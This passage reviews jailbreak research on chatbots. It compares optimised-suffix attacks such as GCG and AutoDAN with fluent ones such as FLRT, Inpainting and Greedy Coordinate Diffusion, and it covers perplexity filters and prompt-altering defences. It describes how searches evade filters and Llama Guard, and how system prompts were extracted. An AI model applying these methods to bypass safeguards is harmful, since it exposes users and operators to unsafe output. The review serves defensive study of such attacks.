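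In Beetham and colleagues' comparison on six target models, AdvPrompter took 22 hours to train and then wrote each suffix in about an eighth of a second, while GCG took 15 minutes per suffix. Average perplexity was 29 for AdvPrompter's suffixes and about 95,000 for GCG's. With one suffix per request, AdvPrompter succeeded 46% of the time and GCG 86%. AdvPrompter reached 87% when it could try 100 suffixes, which took about 13 seconds to write. The fluent attack therefore needed many more attempts to match the unreadable one, but much less computing time after training. The extra attempts would matter most on a service that limits how many requests users can make or watches for repeated harmful requests.

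Beetham and colleagues' own attack, LIAR, requires no training and relies on repeated attempts. It uses GPT-2 to generate random continuations of the harmful request. Averaged across the target models, it succeeded 33% of the time with one continuation and 79% with 100. Some of those models were probably easy to attack, so these averages overstate how well random text would work against a chatbot with strong refusal training.

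### Better searches with a fluency penalty

Like He and Glass's method, COLD-Attack (2024) and FLRT (2024) penalize text that isn't fluent. COLD-Attack combines its requirements into a single score, called an energy, that is low when a text is both fluent and likely to work. In *FLRT*, Thompson and Sklar cite a 67% success rate for COLD-Attack on Llama-2, with a perplexity of about 27, and consider it the strongest fluent competitor to their own method.

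Thompson and Sklar changed the target as well as the search. They found that Llama-2 could go back to refusing after a compliant opening. A badly chosen opening can also make the search harder. For one harmful request, the probability that Llama-3 would begin its reply with "Here" was about four in a million. For "Sure", it was about eight in a quadrillion, 500 million times lower.

They therefore trained a copy of each chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The search still aimed for the first few words of a compliant reply, but it also favoured inputs that made the original chatbot behave like its compliant copy. This gave the search a target the chatbot could plausibly produce. The search could also lengthen or shorten the input, and longer inputs scored better on attack success and fluency combined.

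FLRT succeeded on 96% of 520 harmful requests to Llama-2, as judged by GPT-4o, with an average perplexity of 33 for the whole prompt. This is much better than the 2023 results for GCG with a fluency penalty. But Thompson and Sklar acknowledge that the prompts often repeated tokens, so their low perplexity doesn't mean they were readable.

### Low perplexity without readability

When Thompson and Sklar penalised only the perplexity under the attacked model, the search found text with a perplexity of 17.6 that they judged to be nonsense, though they did not test this with readers. They give two reasons why nonsense can have low perplexity. Repetition lowers perplexity, as it had in Song, Rush and Shmatikov's unreadable texts in 2020. A search can also find strange strings to which one model happens to assign high probability.

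Thompson and Sklar responded by averaging the perplexity scores of several models, because an unnatural string that scores well on one is less likely to score well on the others. They also added a penalty for repeated tokens, which they admit falls too heavily on common words such as "the". With both changes, they optimised a single prompt on ten requests and three chatbots. It succeeded on 88% to 90% of new requests to each chatbot. It also worked on 69% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 12% to 15% of requests to versions of GPT-4 and 3% of requests to Llama-3.

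This prompt's perplexity averaged 118, well above that of the earlier prompts, which repeated tokens. Some of the increase may come from the prompt having to work for many requests and several chatbots. Still, the repetitive prompts would rank as more fluent if judged by perplexity alone. The new prompt doesn't read like ordinary writing either. Much of it is a rambling description that moves from an approaching storm to distant galaxies, and Thompson and Sklar say they are unsure what to make of it.

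Text can also be fluent in short stretches without making sense as a whole. When the search began with a long random string, it sometimes produced a passage of English, then one of French and one of Japanese. Most tokens were probable given their neighbours, which kept the average perplexity low.

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, found an even wider gap between perplexity and readability. To avoid disputes about what counts as harmful, they counted an output as unsafe only if it contained the word "purple". They trained three chatbots to avoid the word and added a perplexity filter, after which ordinary GCG suffixes failed every time. But when the researchers adapted the inputs to the filter, the defence succeeded in only 0% to 24% of tests, depending on the chatbot.

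Almost all the adapted inputs had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions, although each still contained an unreadable suffix. Predictable text elsewhere in the input brought the overall perplexity down. Kim and colleagues conclude that no classifier based on perplexity or length could have stopped this attack. That is true of classifiers that score the whole input, but a windowed filter like Jain and colleagues' might have stopped it.

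Human ratings are more direct evidence of readability, but few of these studies collected any. Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, surveyed 52 people, mostly university students, about prompts from four attacks. One was their own, GASP, which trains a language model to write suffixes using only the target chatbot's replies as feedback. They report that 79% of participants found GASP's prompts the easiest to read, while 16% chose AdvPrompter's. The exact percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people, but they fit 260 judgements, five per participant.

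GCG and AutoDAN (apparently Liu's) shared the remaining 5% or so. The survey suggests that AdvPrompter's prompts were less readable than their low perplexity would imply, at least next to GASP's. However, Basani and Zhang were testing their own method, and they compared the attacks only with each other, so even the most readable of the four might look odd beside a genuine message. They also had a language model rate the prompts' readability, and it gave PAIR a score similar to GASP's 0.94 out of 1.

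### What instruction-following changed

He and Glass's chatbots had learned only which replies tend to follow which remarks. If a user had asked one to say a particular sentence, it would have given the usual reply to such a remark in its training data. Developers trained later models to follow instructions, so a user can ask for a particular output in plain words. One interpretation is that attackers could then use fluent text to get chosen outputs directly, and refusal training became the main obstacle.

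If so, plain harmful requests should work on models with little refusal training and fail on models with a lot. Sadasivan and colleagues' tests without any attack fit this pattern. Pythia, Falcon and Guanaco each gave at least one reply without a refusal phrase to 93% or more of the requests, compared with 43% for Mistral, 7% for Vicuna-7B and 0% for Llama-2. Each model had five tries per request, which can raise the rate a lot. Zhu and colleagues found that Guanaco complied with 28% of requests in one try, and five independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once 81% of the time (1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 0.81). Pythia still complied with 84% in one try, although a reply without a refusal phrase is not necessarily a useful answer.

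The Purple Problem study gives cleaner evidence because it compares the same chatbots before and after training. Before training, the chatbots used the word "purple" in 85% to 89% of their answers to ordinary questions about purple things. After Kim and colleagues trained them to prefer answers without the word, they never used it in response to the same questions. GCG suffixes still produced the word at least 96% of the time, but they were harder to find. On one chatbot, the search needed a suffix of at least 100 tokens instead of 20. The training therefore blocked plain questions but not optimised suffixes, as the interpretation would predict. However, Kim and colleagues did not search for fluent attacks on these chatbots before adding the filter, so some fluent inputs might still have worked.

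Zhu and colleagues also used AutoDAN to reveal system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation begins. They started the search with no text and set the opening words of the system prompts as the target output. One published prompt from the search is a polite request to repeat the earlier questions and instructions. On Vicuna-7B, the prompts found this way recovered most of the text of 96% of new system prompts.

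The search was free to combine any likely tokens and found a plain instruction, which fits the interpretation well. However, Zhu and colleagues' own plain-English request for the previous instructions worked only 2% of the time. Fluent text could get the output, but success depended heavily on the exact wording. Many of AutoDAN's jailbreak suffixes also turned into instructions about the setting, language or format of the answer. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these suffixes work partly because training to follow detailed instructions competes with training to refuse.

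Fluent inputs could already make He and Glass's early chatbots give many specific replies, so the contrast with current assistants is less sharp than the interpretation suggests. The early chatbots had a limited range of outputs, as the failed attempts to make them produce random strings of words had shown. A current assistant can repeat such a string on request.

Refusal training makes unreadable attacks harder as well as fluent ones. GCG suffixes that Zhu and colleagues optimised for one request worked on 44% of other requests to Vicuna but only 12% to Llama-2. AutoDAN's success rate was 78% on Vicuna and 35% on Llama-2, where its suffixes had an average perplexity of 769. Giving less weight to the target output lowered the perplexity to about 200, but success fell to about 10%. On Llama-2, unlike Vicuna, AutoDAN had to give up a good deal of fluency to succeed. The size of these differences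 is uncertain because different judges scored the results for the two models and the Llama-2 results varied widely between runs.

Fluent triggers may have become more common because models got better at predicting text, not because of instruction training. Jones and colleagues had found more natural triggers for GPT-J than for the smaller GPT-2, and neither model was instruction-trained. Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same fluent and unconstrained searches on a model before and after instruction training, which none of these studies did.

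## 2024–2026: Whether the trade-off lies in the models or in the search methods

In 2023, Jain and colleagues left open whether GCG's difficulty producing fluent inputs came from a weak search. If it did, a better search should find readable inputs that work as well as unreadable ones. But a model may respond more strongly to some unreadable inputs than to any readable one, in which case no search could close the gap. Later researchers compared optimised gibberish with plain requests, and ran stronger searches with a fluency constraint.

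### Optimised gibberish against a plain request

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used GCG to search for unreadable prompts that would produce 800 target outputs. They took 200 targets from each of four sources: opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines, opening sentences of corporate emails, and the harmful strings in AdvBench. The search ran for 1,000 steps and optimized all 20 tokens of the prompt, so the prompt did not have to contain a request. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained the exact target text under greedy decoding. The table gives the success rates in percent for two sizes of Vicuna and Llama-2.

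| Source of targets | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 66 | 71 | 40 | 30 |
| News headlines | 40 | 44 | 29 | 13 |
| Emails | 35 | 35 | 20 | 13 |
| Harmful strings | 81 | 77 | 55 | 42 |

Harmful strings were the easiest targets on all four models, even though part of the models' training was meant to stop them from producing such text. Cherepanova and Zou infer that this training does not carry over to inputs so unlike ordinary language. However, the four sets of targets also differed in other ways that affected success.

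For targets of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on Llama-2-7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, success fell below 20% on Vicuna-7B and below 10% on Llama-2-7B. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Llama-2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. When Jain and colleagues added a fluency penalty, 20-token suffixes had done worse than ten-token ones. The models and targets were different, but the contrast suggests that GCG can benefit from extra tokens when it doesn't also have to keep them fluent.

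When Cherepanova and Zou compared whole sets of targets, the more predictable sets were also easier to produce. Wikipedia sentences and harmful strings had the lowest average perplexity and the highest success rates, but there was no clear relationship between perplexity and success for individual targets. Attacks aimed at strings of random tokens succeeded less than 3% of the time. He and Glass had likewise failed to produce their random targets in 2018.

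One test used GCG to try to force the same 60 sentences about Harry Potter from two versions of Llama-2-7B. It succeeded with 66% of them on the ordinary model and 36% on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The retrained version gave the sentences lower probabilities.

Cherepanova and Zou compared gibberish prompts with natural-language requests, each consisting of "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. They measured the loss, the average negative log-probability per target token, after each kind of prompt.

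| Source of targets | Llama-2-7B, gibberish | Llama-2-7B, plain request | Vicuna-7B, gibberish | Vicuna-7B, plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| News headlines | 0.82 | 1.92 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Emails | 1.02 | 2.30 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Harmful strings | 0.48 | 2.50 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

On Llama-2-7B, gibberish made every kind of target more probable. The gap for Wikipedia sentences was 1.3 per token, so a ten-token sentence with that gap is e^(1.3 × 10), or about 440,000, times more probable after the gibberish than after the plain request. Llama-2-13B gave similar results.

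This is the most direct evidence that a model can respond more strongly to unreadable text, but the comparison is biased towards gibberish. GCG optimised a separate prompt for every target, while the plain request used one fixed, untuned wording. The loss also counts only replies that start with the target, so a chatbot that opened with a polite phrase and then repeated the sentence perfectly would get a high loss. Cherepanova and Zou do not report how often the plain request produced the target. They also describe the Llama-2 result as one about successful gibberish prompts, and if the averages leave out the failures, the comparison is biased further.

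On the two Vicuna models, the plain request had a lower loss than GCG's best gibberish in seven of eight comparisons, even though it required no search. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that Vicuna's training on users' chatbot conversations made it more responsive to such requests.

### Traces of meaning in the strings

The strings were as improbable as random ones. Their perplexity under Llama-2-7B was about 124,000, compared with 105,000 for random tokens and 60 for the natural prompts. But they were still related to their targets. On average, about two of a string's 20 tokens also appeared in the target. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained tokens such as "wiki", which never appeared in the targets, and some strings for headlines contained "news" or "title". Cherepanova and Zou think the search exploits associations the models learned in training, such as the link between "wiki"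 and the style of an encyclopedia entry.

The rest of a string seems to depend on much narrower quirks. When Cherepanova and Zou removed or replaced a single token, more than 70% of the working prompts failed. On Llama-2, deleting the punctuation made 97% of them fail. A person's request would usually still work with a comma missing, although Cherepanova and Zou did not test the plain requests this way.

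The search method also mattered. AutoPrompt, the older gradient search, produced 15% of the Wikipedia targets on Llama-2-7B, while GCG produced 40%. If one unconstrained search can miss so many triggers that another finds, a fluent search may be missing many too.

### A fluency penalty without a filter

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested fluency penalties in a search for short inputs that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. This task has no target output and no filter to evade. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that responds to some pattern in the text, such as a topic or a particular word. Researchers use inputs that activate a feature to work out what it represents.

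Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty could still help with this task, either by steering the search away from dead ends or by making the resulting prompts easier to interpret. For the first test, they ran GCG on 50 features, most of them difficult, with penalty weights from 0.3 to 9. Higher weights led to weaker activation across the whole set. For the second, three raters, one of them an author, judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features revealed the pattern. A penalty weight of 1 made no significant difference to their ratings. Among prompts found without a penalty, those that activated the feature more strongly also tended to be clearer.

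These results fit the view that a fluency penalty makes attacks less successful, but the same study found that GCG was unreliable even without one. Separate runs from the same starting prompt typically ended at quite different activations, and GCG's gradient ranking placed many useful replacement tokens near the bottom. Starting from text that the model had generated beat starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons, so probable text was a useful starting point even though penalizing improbable text hindered the search.

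Cardoso and colleagues built their own search, also called ADAPT, around these findings. It builds several groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, keeps the groups apart so that one early success doesn't displace the rest, and applies most of its fluency penalty late in the search. ADAPT produced stronger activation than GCG for 70% of 486 features, and the raters found its prompts clearer. However, activating a feature strongly is a different goal from forcing a chosen reply, and a prompt can reveal a pattern clearly without reading like ordinary writing.

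### A limit based on pairs of tokens

A stronger test of the search explanation is to give several attacks the same fluency limit and adapt each one to it. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues did this, using a very simple language model to measure fluency. The model predicts each token only from the one before it, using counts from about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts. If token b follows token a in 2% of a's appearances, the model gives b a probability of about 0.02 after a. Adding one to every count ensures that no pair has a probability of zero.

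The limit applies to every run of eight consecutive tokens in the input. Such a window contains seven pairs, so its perplexity is

(1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7)

An input passes if the perplexity of every window is below 38,276. Boreiko and colleagues chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from natural text would pass. About the same share of prompts in a separate collection of instructions also passed.

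A model based on pairs has practical advantages over a neural network such as GPT-2. The score is the same whichever chatbot is under attack, and anyone can look up which pair made a window improbable. Checking a candidate takes only a table lookup, so the limit adds little computation to a search. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse at separating natural text from attacks, because many longer sequences in natural text never appear in the training data.

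Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. Every model received a system prompt telling it to behave safely. They judged the responses with a classifier from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for such attacks. The classifier agreed with human labels on 92% of 2,000 responses.

### Adapted searches under the limit

The most successful attack was a random search. It puts the request in a ready-made template with a 25-token suffix, then changes suffix tokens at random, keeping changes that make the target more probable. Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to accept a change only if the input also passed the limit, and to draw new tokens from the 100,000 most likely pairs. They adapted GCG by removing from its shortlists any token that would break the limit. The following average success rates are percentages.

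| Attack | No limit | With limit, not adapted | With limit, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 89 | 0 | 82 |
| GCG | 28 | 1 | 24 |
| Liu's AutoDAN | 22 | 16 | 19 |
| PAIR | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| BEAST | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The limit stopped nearly all of the GCG and random-search attacks that were not adapted to it. Adapted GCG lost about one in seven of its successes to the limit, and adapted random search lost about one in thirteen. Although the original versions of these two attacks did not account for fluency, the adapted versions had the highest average success rates, ahead of three attacks designed to produce likelier text.

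Comparing an attack with its own adapted version is reasonably fair, since the model, requests and judge stay the same. Comparing random search with PAIR is much less fair. Part of random search's success may come from its template, which Boreiko and colleagues did not test on its own. Random search could also take up to 100,000 steps, and the judge checked up to ten of the inputs it found along the way. GCG had no template, and its lead was less consistent, with Liu's AutoDAN beating it on four of the ten models under the limit.

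The effect of the limit also varied by model. It cut random search's success rate from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Even without a limit, the suffixes for the newer model contained more common pairs than those for Llama-2. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish, which would push a search towards more natural text. If so, part of the trade-off lies in the models, and its size depends on how developers trained them.

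### Comparison with the 2023 result

No setting of GCG had clearly produced suffixes that both passed Jain and colleagues' windowed filter and worked. With the pair-based limit, GCG still succeeded on 60% of requests to Vicuna-13B, compared with 70% without the limit. One likely reason is that a fixed limit, unlike Jain and colleagues' penalty, lets the search concentrate on the target once an input passes.

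The two filters are too different for this comparison to settle the matter, since Jain and colleagues measured perplexity with the chatbot itself. Boreiko and colleagues therefore also ran random search against a filter that used Llama-2-7B's own perplexity in each window. The search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests, down from 90% without a filter. This matched its success rate with the pair-based limit but took about 4.5 times as much computation.

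This is good evidence that the searches of 2023 were too weak, because Llama-2 usually resists attacks better than Vicuna does. But some of the difference may come from different thresholds. Boreiko and colleagues set theirs at 5,000, which would let 99.9% of varied natural text through. Jain and colleagues' threshold, based on the AdvBench requests, may have been stricter.

Random search lost few of its successes under a loose pair-based limit. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered the threshold to a level that 95% of natural text would still pass, it lost most of them and struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. It is unclear whether more natural suffixes that work on Llama-2 are rare or whether random search is bad at finding them. The suffixes it found under tighter limits still worked well on most of the larger models tested, including versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

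### Less predictable than guessing

The threshold of 38,276 is so high that passing it is weak evidence of readability. The pair counts rely on a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 32,000. A model that guessed evenly among all those tokens would have a perplexity of exactly 32,000 on any text, so an input can pass the threshold while being less predictable than it would be under blind guessing.

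The threshold has to be high because a window contains only seven pairs, and one unusual name or piece of code can make a pair extremely improbable. Allowing for such cases in natural text also leaves room for gibberish. A window with three pairs that each have a probability of one in a billion can still pass if the other four have probabilities of one in 18:

(10⁹ × 10⁹ × 10⁹ × 18⁴)^(1/7) ≈ 37,500

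For Llama-2-7B, the adapted random search produced suffixes with a median pair-based perplexity of 36,045, just under the limit, compared with 12 million before adaptation. Llama-2's own perplexity for the suffixes, also measured in eight-token windows, fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, but the natural prompts in Cherepanova and Zou's study had a perplexity of about 60 under the same model. The example that Boreiko and colleagues publish consists largely of English words but has no discernible grammatical structure.

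The limit also blocks text that people can read. When Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests, it rejected 69% of the Finnish versions and 38% of the French ones, but only 0.3% of the English originals. It rejected none of the Korean or Chinese versions, so the amount of each language in the training text does not fully explain its errors.

The results therefore show that attackers can avoid rare pairs of tokens with little downside, which is a much easier requirement to meet than fluency. The suffix itself could pass here, whereas in Kim and colleagues' test with the word "purple", unreadable suffixes had passed with the help of predictable text elsewhere in the input.

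### Sampling a prompt to fit the reply

Some recent attacks start from a model that writes likely text, as NUTS did in 2020, so they don't have to repair gibberish afterwards. Ordinary language models are awkward for this because they write from left to right and give the probability of a reply after a prompt, while an attacker wants to find prompts that are likely to come before a particular reply.

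A diffusion language model can generate a prompt from a reply as well as a reply from a prompt. It starts with text in which some or all tokens are masked, or blank, and fills them in over several passes, using any text already on either side of each gap. Lüdke, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, fix a harmful reply, leave the prompt blank, and let the model fill it in. They restore the reply after every pass so that only the prompt changes. They call the attack Inpainting, a term for filling in missing parts of an image.

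Inpainting needs no access to the chatbot until the attacker sends it the finished prompts, because it uses a diffusion model that somebody else has already trained on general text. The Reverse Dialogue Generator, from 2019, also worked backwards from a reply, but it had to learn from 160,000 of the target chatbot's replies.

Success then depends on α, the share of sampled prompts that would work on a given chatbot. Even if α is 5%, at least one of 100 independent prompts would work more than 99% of the time. Lüdke and colleagues argue that α should often be large enough because the diffusion model and the chatbot were trained on much the same text, and so should have learned largely the same links between prompts and replies. If so, many triggers lie among the prompts that would naturally come before the reply, rather than being scattered at random among all possible inputs, as the counting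 argument assumed. Training a chatbot to refuse lowers α, so the attacker needs more samples.

In tests by Lüdke and colleagues, Inpainting, which samples likely text, succeeded on every request to the ordinary Llama-3-8B. On three versions of that model with extra training to resist attacks, it succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, while GCG, which is free to use gibberish, succeeded 1% to 20% of the time. They describe Inpainting's prompts as having low perplexity.

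However, an attack counted as successful if any of the sampled prompts worked, so Inpainting's 100% is not the success rate of a typical prompt. Best-of-N, another attack that relies on many attempts, also reached 100% on the ordinary model, but its rate on the hardened versions ranged from 2% to 77%, so repeated attempts alone do not explain Inpainting's results there.

### Greedy Coordinate Diffusion

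Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that requiring coherent text during the search often kept earlier attacks from reaching the exact target. They add that attacks that stayed coherent often changed the meaning of the request, so the chatbot answered a more harmless one.

Their results offer some support for the second claim. Mistral-7B complied with 25 of 48 harmful requests sent unchanged, but with only 20 when PAIR rewrote them and 24 when a similar attack called TAP did. Those differences are small, but rewriting clearly didn't help. The evidence for the first claim is weaker. Liu's AutoDAN failed on every request to Llama-3-8B, but so did GCG, which doesn't require coherent text, so coherence can't be the whole explanation.

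Their own method, GCD, keeps GCG's habit of testing many single-token changes but takes its candidates from a diffusion model instead of from gradients:

1. Give the diffusion model an instruction that describes the attack, followed by 80 blank tokens for the prompt.
2. Choose a quarter of the positions at random and take the diffusion model's 32 most likely tokens for each.
3. Pick about a tenth of these candidates at random and fill any remaining blanks in one pass, so that the chatbot under attack receives a complete text.
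4. Score each text by the target's loss plus a small penalty for perplexity, and keep the token that led to the best score.
5. Repeat for up to 800 steps.

The search targets a compliant opening to the chatbot's reply, as in GCG. Once the chatbot produces this opening exactly, the search continues and has the chatbot generate full replies. One language model rates the replies, and another picks the final prompt from a pool of at least eight, usually those with the best-rated replies. The attacker needs the chatbot's token probabilities but not its weights.

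The next table gives success rates in percent on the 48 requests, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. The last two columns show the average perplexity of GCD's prompts under the attacked chatbot and the threshold of a filter that would block 10% of ordinary user prompts.

| Chatbot | GCG | Best other attack | GCD | GCD's perplexity | Filter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 23 (Inpainting) | 85 | 78 | 378 |
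| Llama-3-70B | 4 | 29 (Inpainting) | 71 | 66 | 304 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69 | 92 (Liu's AutoDAN) | 98 | 105 | 536 |
| Mistral-7B | 77 | 96 (Liu's AutoDAN) | 100 | 44 | 245 |

The filter reduced GCG's success rate to zero on all four chatbots but did not reduce GCD's on any of them. These thresholds are also far stricter than the one for token pairs. In this test, the attack that produced likelier text also succeeded more often, even without a filter.

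GCG was at a disadvantage, however. To save computing power, Turbal and colleagues stored the chatbots' weights at reduced precision and limited every attack to an hour. At higher precision, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 0% to 25%. GCG also had no step that rated full replies and picked the best prompt. Picking at random from GCD's best-rated prompts gave the same 85%, so the exact choice of the final prompt mattered little, but this still relied on the ratings. On Qwen and Mistral, GCD's lead over Liu's AutoDAN was only two or three requests.

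GCD's search also seems to have worked better than GCG's. GCD reduced the target's loss on Llama-3-8B to 0.073 on average, whereas GCG stalled at 0.288. However, GCG adds only a short suffix to a fixed request, while GCD writes an entire 80-token prompt, so the lower loss may come partly from having more text to change.

When Turbal and colleagues removed the perplexity penalty from GCD, average perplexity on Llama-3-8B rose from 78 to 949, and the success rate with the filter in place fell from 85% to 17%. The diffusion model's suggestions were therefore not enough to keep the text predictable. The paper does not report the success rate without the filter, so the experiment does not show whether the less fluent prompts worked better. Turbal and colleagues call the prompts human-readable, but they support this with perplexity scores and examples instead of readers' ratings.

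It is also hard to establish whether the reply serves the original request. A second judge, StrongREJECT, was used to rate from 0 to 1 how fully a response carries out the harmful request. On Qwen, Inpainting succeeded on 85% of requests according to HarmBench, and PAIR on only 25%. The order reversed under StrongREJECT, with Inpainting averaging 0.43 and PAIR 0.52. GCD did well with both judges, although Liu's AutoDAN scored slightly higher than GCD on Qwen with StrongREJECT.

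The GCD prompts for Llama-3-8B were fluent, but Llama Guard, a Meta classifier for harmful content, blocked all of them until Turbal and colleagues added its verdict to the search objective. With that addition, 88% of the attacks both passed the classifier and worked, and average perplexity rose from 78 to 123.

### One chatbot, three sets of results

Three of these studies tested some of the same attacks on Llama-3-8B, but their success rates differ so much that figures from different studies can't be compared.

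| Attack | Boreiko and colleagues | Turbal and colleagues | Lüdke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9 | 0 | 70 |
| Liu's AutoDAN | 4 | 0 | 59 |
| PAIR | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| Inpainting | not tested | 23 | 100 |

Boreiko and colleagues gave the chatbot a safety prompt, and Turbal and colleagues used reduced precision and a time limit. Much of the difference for Inpainting probably comes from counting an attack as successful if any of several sampled prompts works. If each prompt had a 23% chance of working, at least one of 20 independent prompts would work more than 99% of the time.

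GCG did far better than PAIR in Lüdke and colleagues' test but slightly worse in Turbal and colleagues'. Someone comparing only these two attacks could conclude from the first study that writing readable text, as PAIR does, is a serious handicap, and from the second that it is no handicap at all.

He and Glass estimated how many triggers their unconstrained search had missed with the normal targets, but none of the three studies made such an estimate for fluent triggers. Cherepanova and Zou's plain request would allow a similar check on Vicuna, because it is a fluent prompt that makes most of their targets very probable. If a fluent search did much worse than that request on the same targets, the search would be at fault.

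## 2023–2026: Realistic attackers and the limits of filtering

Researchers have disagreed about how much fluency matters partly because they had different situations in mind. He and Glass worried about people who might trigger an abusive reply by accident, while Jain and colleagues considered users who deliberately attack a chatbot. Other attackers must get their input past a filter or a human reviewer, or plant text in a document that a model will read later.

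### Accidental triggers

He and Glass had the strongest reason to care about natural inputs, because in their situation nobody is attacking. The number of bad replies that a developer should expect from N messages is

N × Σ P(a user sends x) × P(bad reply | x)

where the sum runs over every possible input x. A string of unrelated tokens may produce a bad reply every time, but it adds almost nothing to this total because almost nobody would send it. A developer who wants to know how often a chatbot insults ordinary users can therefore ignore such strings.

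A fluent trigger is not necessarily likely either, since nobody will ever write most of the possible fluent sentences. The number of bad replies depends on how often users send any of the triggers. If one message in a billion is a trigger, a service that handles a billion messages a day would be expected to produce about one bad reply a day.

Developers can estimate how often common failures occur more directly by checking the replies to a sample of real messages. But a sample of a million messages would probably miss a one-in-a-billion failure, which a search for natural triggers can still find.

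A perplexity filter helps little here because accidental triggers look like other inputs. Checking the chatbot's reply makes more sense, since the harm is in the reply and the user has no reason to disguise anything.

### Users who attack a chatbot directly

Researchers studying image classifiers usually limit the attacker to changes a person would not notice. Jain and colleagues argue that this restriction makes little sense for chatbots, because the attacker types the prompt and normally nobody else reads it before the model does. The only limit on the prompt is the model's maximum input length, which is usually too large to matter.

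They would instead limit the attacker's computing budget, measured by how many times the attacker can run the model. A defence is then worth having if it makes attacks require much more computation, even if it can't rule them out.

They also doubt that attackers who have a model's weights need a suffix, since such attackers could retrain the model until it stopped refusing. Suffixes are more useful against chatbots whose weights are secret. An attacker might use one to make a company's customer service chatbot grant a refund or reveal another customer's details.

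A direct attacker who faces no filter has no reason to give up success for readability, but fluency may still help indirectly. AutoDAN's readable suffixes transferred from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 far better than GCG's did, and training may have made some models resist gibberish. So even when nobody checks the input and an attack needn't look innocent, the most effective attack may be a readable one.

A computing budget also does little to limit attackers who copy a prompt that already works. Once somebody has found or written the prompt, anyone can use it without repeating that work. Jain and colleagues were concerned with attacks produced by optimisation, where the budget is a more natural limit.

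Boreiko and colleagues limited improbable text for a different reason: to compare attacks under the same constraint. If one attack may use any string and another may use only likely text, a higher success rate for the first doesn't show that it is the better search. This justifies using their pair-based limit in experiments even if no real service has such a filter. Among real obstacles, the limit most resembles a loose automatic filter, because text can pass it and still look like nonsense to a human reviewer. Researchers can also combine the limit with a computing budget, so the two positions don't conflict.

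### An audit with readable jailbreaks

Attackers who expect a perplexity filter can use a readable jailbreak. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this with 100 prompts that they wrote themselves or collected from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. None of the prompts relies on an optimised suffix, and many put the request in a fictional scenario or assign the model a character to play.

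They ran six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on their own computer. A model run this way lacks the moderation that commercial services add, so its owner has to supply any filter. They used the classifier Llama Guard to determine whether each attack had succeeded.

The perplexity filter used a ten-token window and five thresholds. It flagged none of the 3,000 records, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

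These totals make the evidence look larger than it is. The 3,000 records come from 100 prompts, each tested on six models at five thresholds. A prompt that passes the strictest threshold must also pass the other four, so the looser settings add no information about detection. The 346 successes also span all five settings, an average of about 69 per 600 attempts. The rates for individual models imply that 260 of the 346 came from IBM's Granite 4.1 and 55 from Microsoft's Phi-4.

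The result also follows largely from how Pratap and colleagues defined the attacks. Their "semantic jailbreaks" have, by definition, a perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so a perplexity filter should miss them. Alon and Kamfonas's classifier had also missed human-written jailbreaks, and the audit extends that finding to more prompts and newer models. The audit did not include optimised suffixes, so it doesn't show whether this version of the filter would have caught them.

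Pratap and colleagues report that a "token-ratio heuristic" filtered another 803 records without any score above the threshold, but they don't explain how this is consistent with the detector never triggering.

### Defences that alter the prompt

The audit also covered four defences that change the prompt to try to break the attack. The table gives the average success rate across the six models.

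| Defence | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes random characters in ten copies and takes a majority vote | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes text from the end and runs a safety filter on the rest | 13.2% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Blanks out 30% of the tokens and has the model fill them in | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewords the prompt seven ways and takes a majority vote | 16.0% |
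| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 11.5% |

These methods work best against attacks that depend on an exact string or sit at the end of the prompt. Changing a few characters can disable a GCG suffix, but it leaves a fictional scenario intact. Rewording is designed to preserve the prompt's meaning, which is what gets the model to comply in these jailbreaks. Deleting the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt did not change the success rate, which suggests that the attack was not concentrated at the end.

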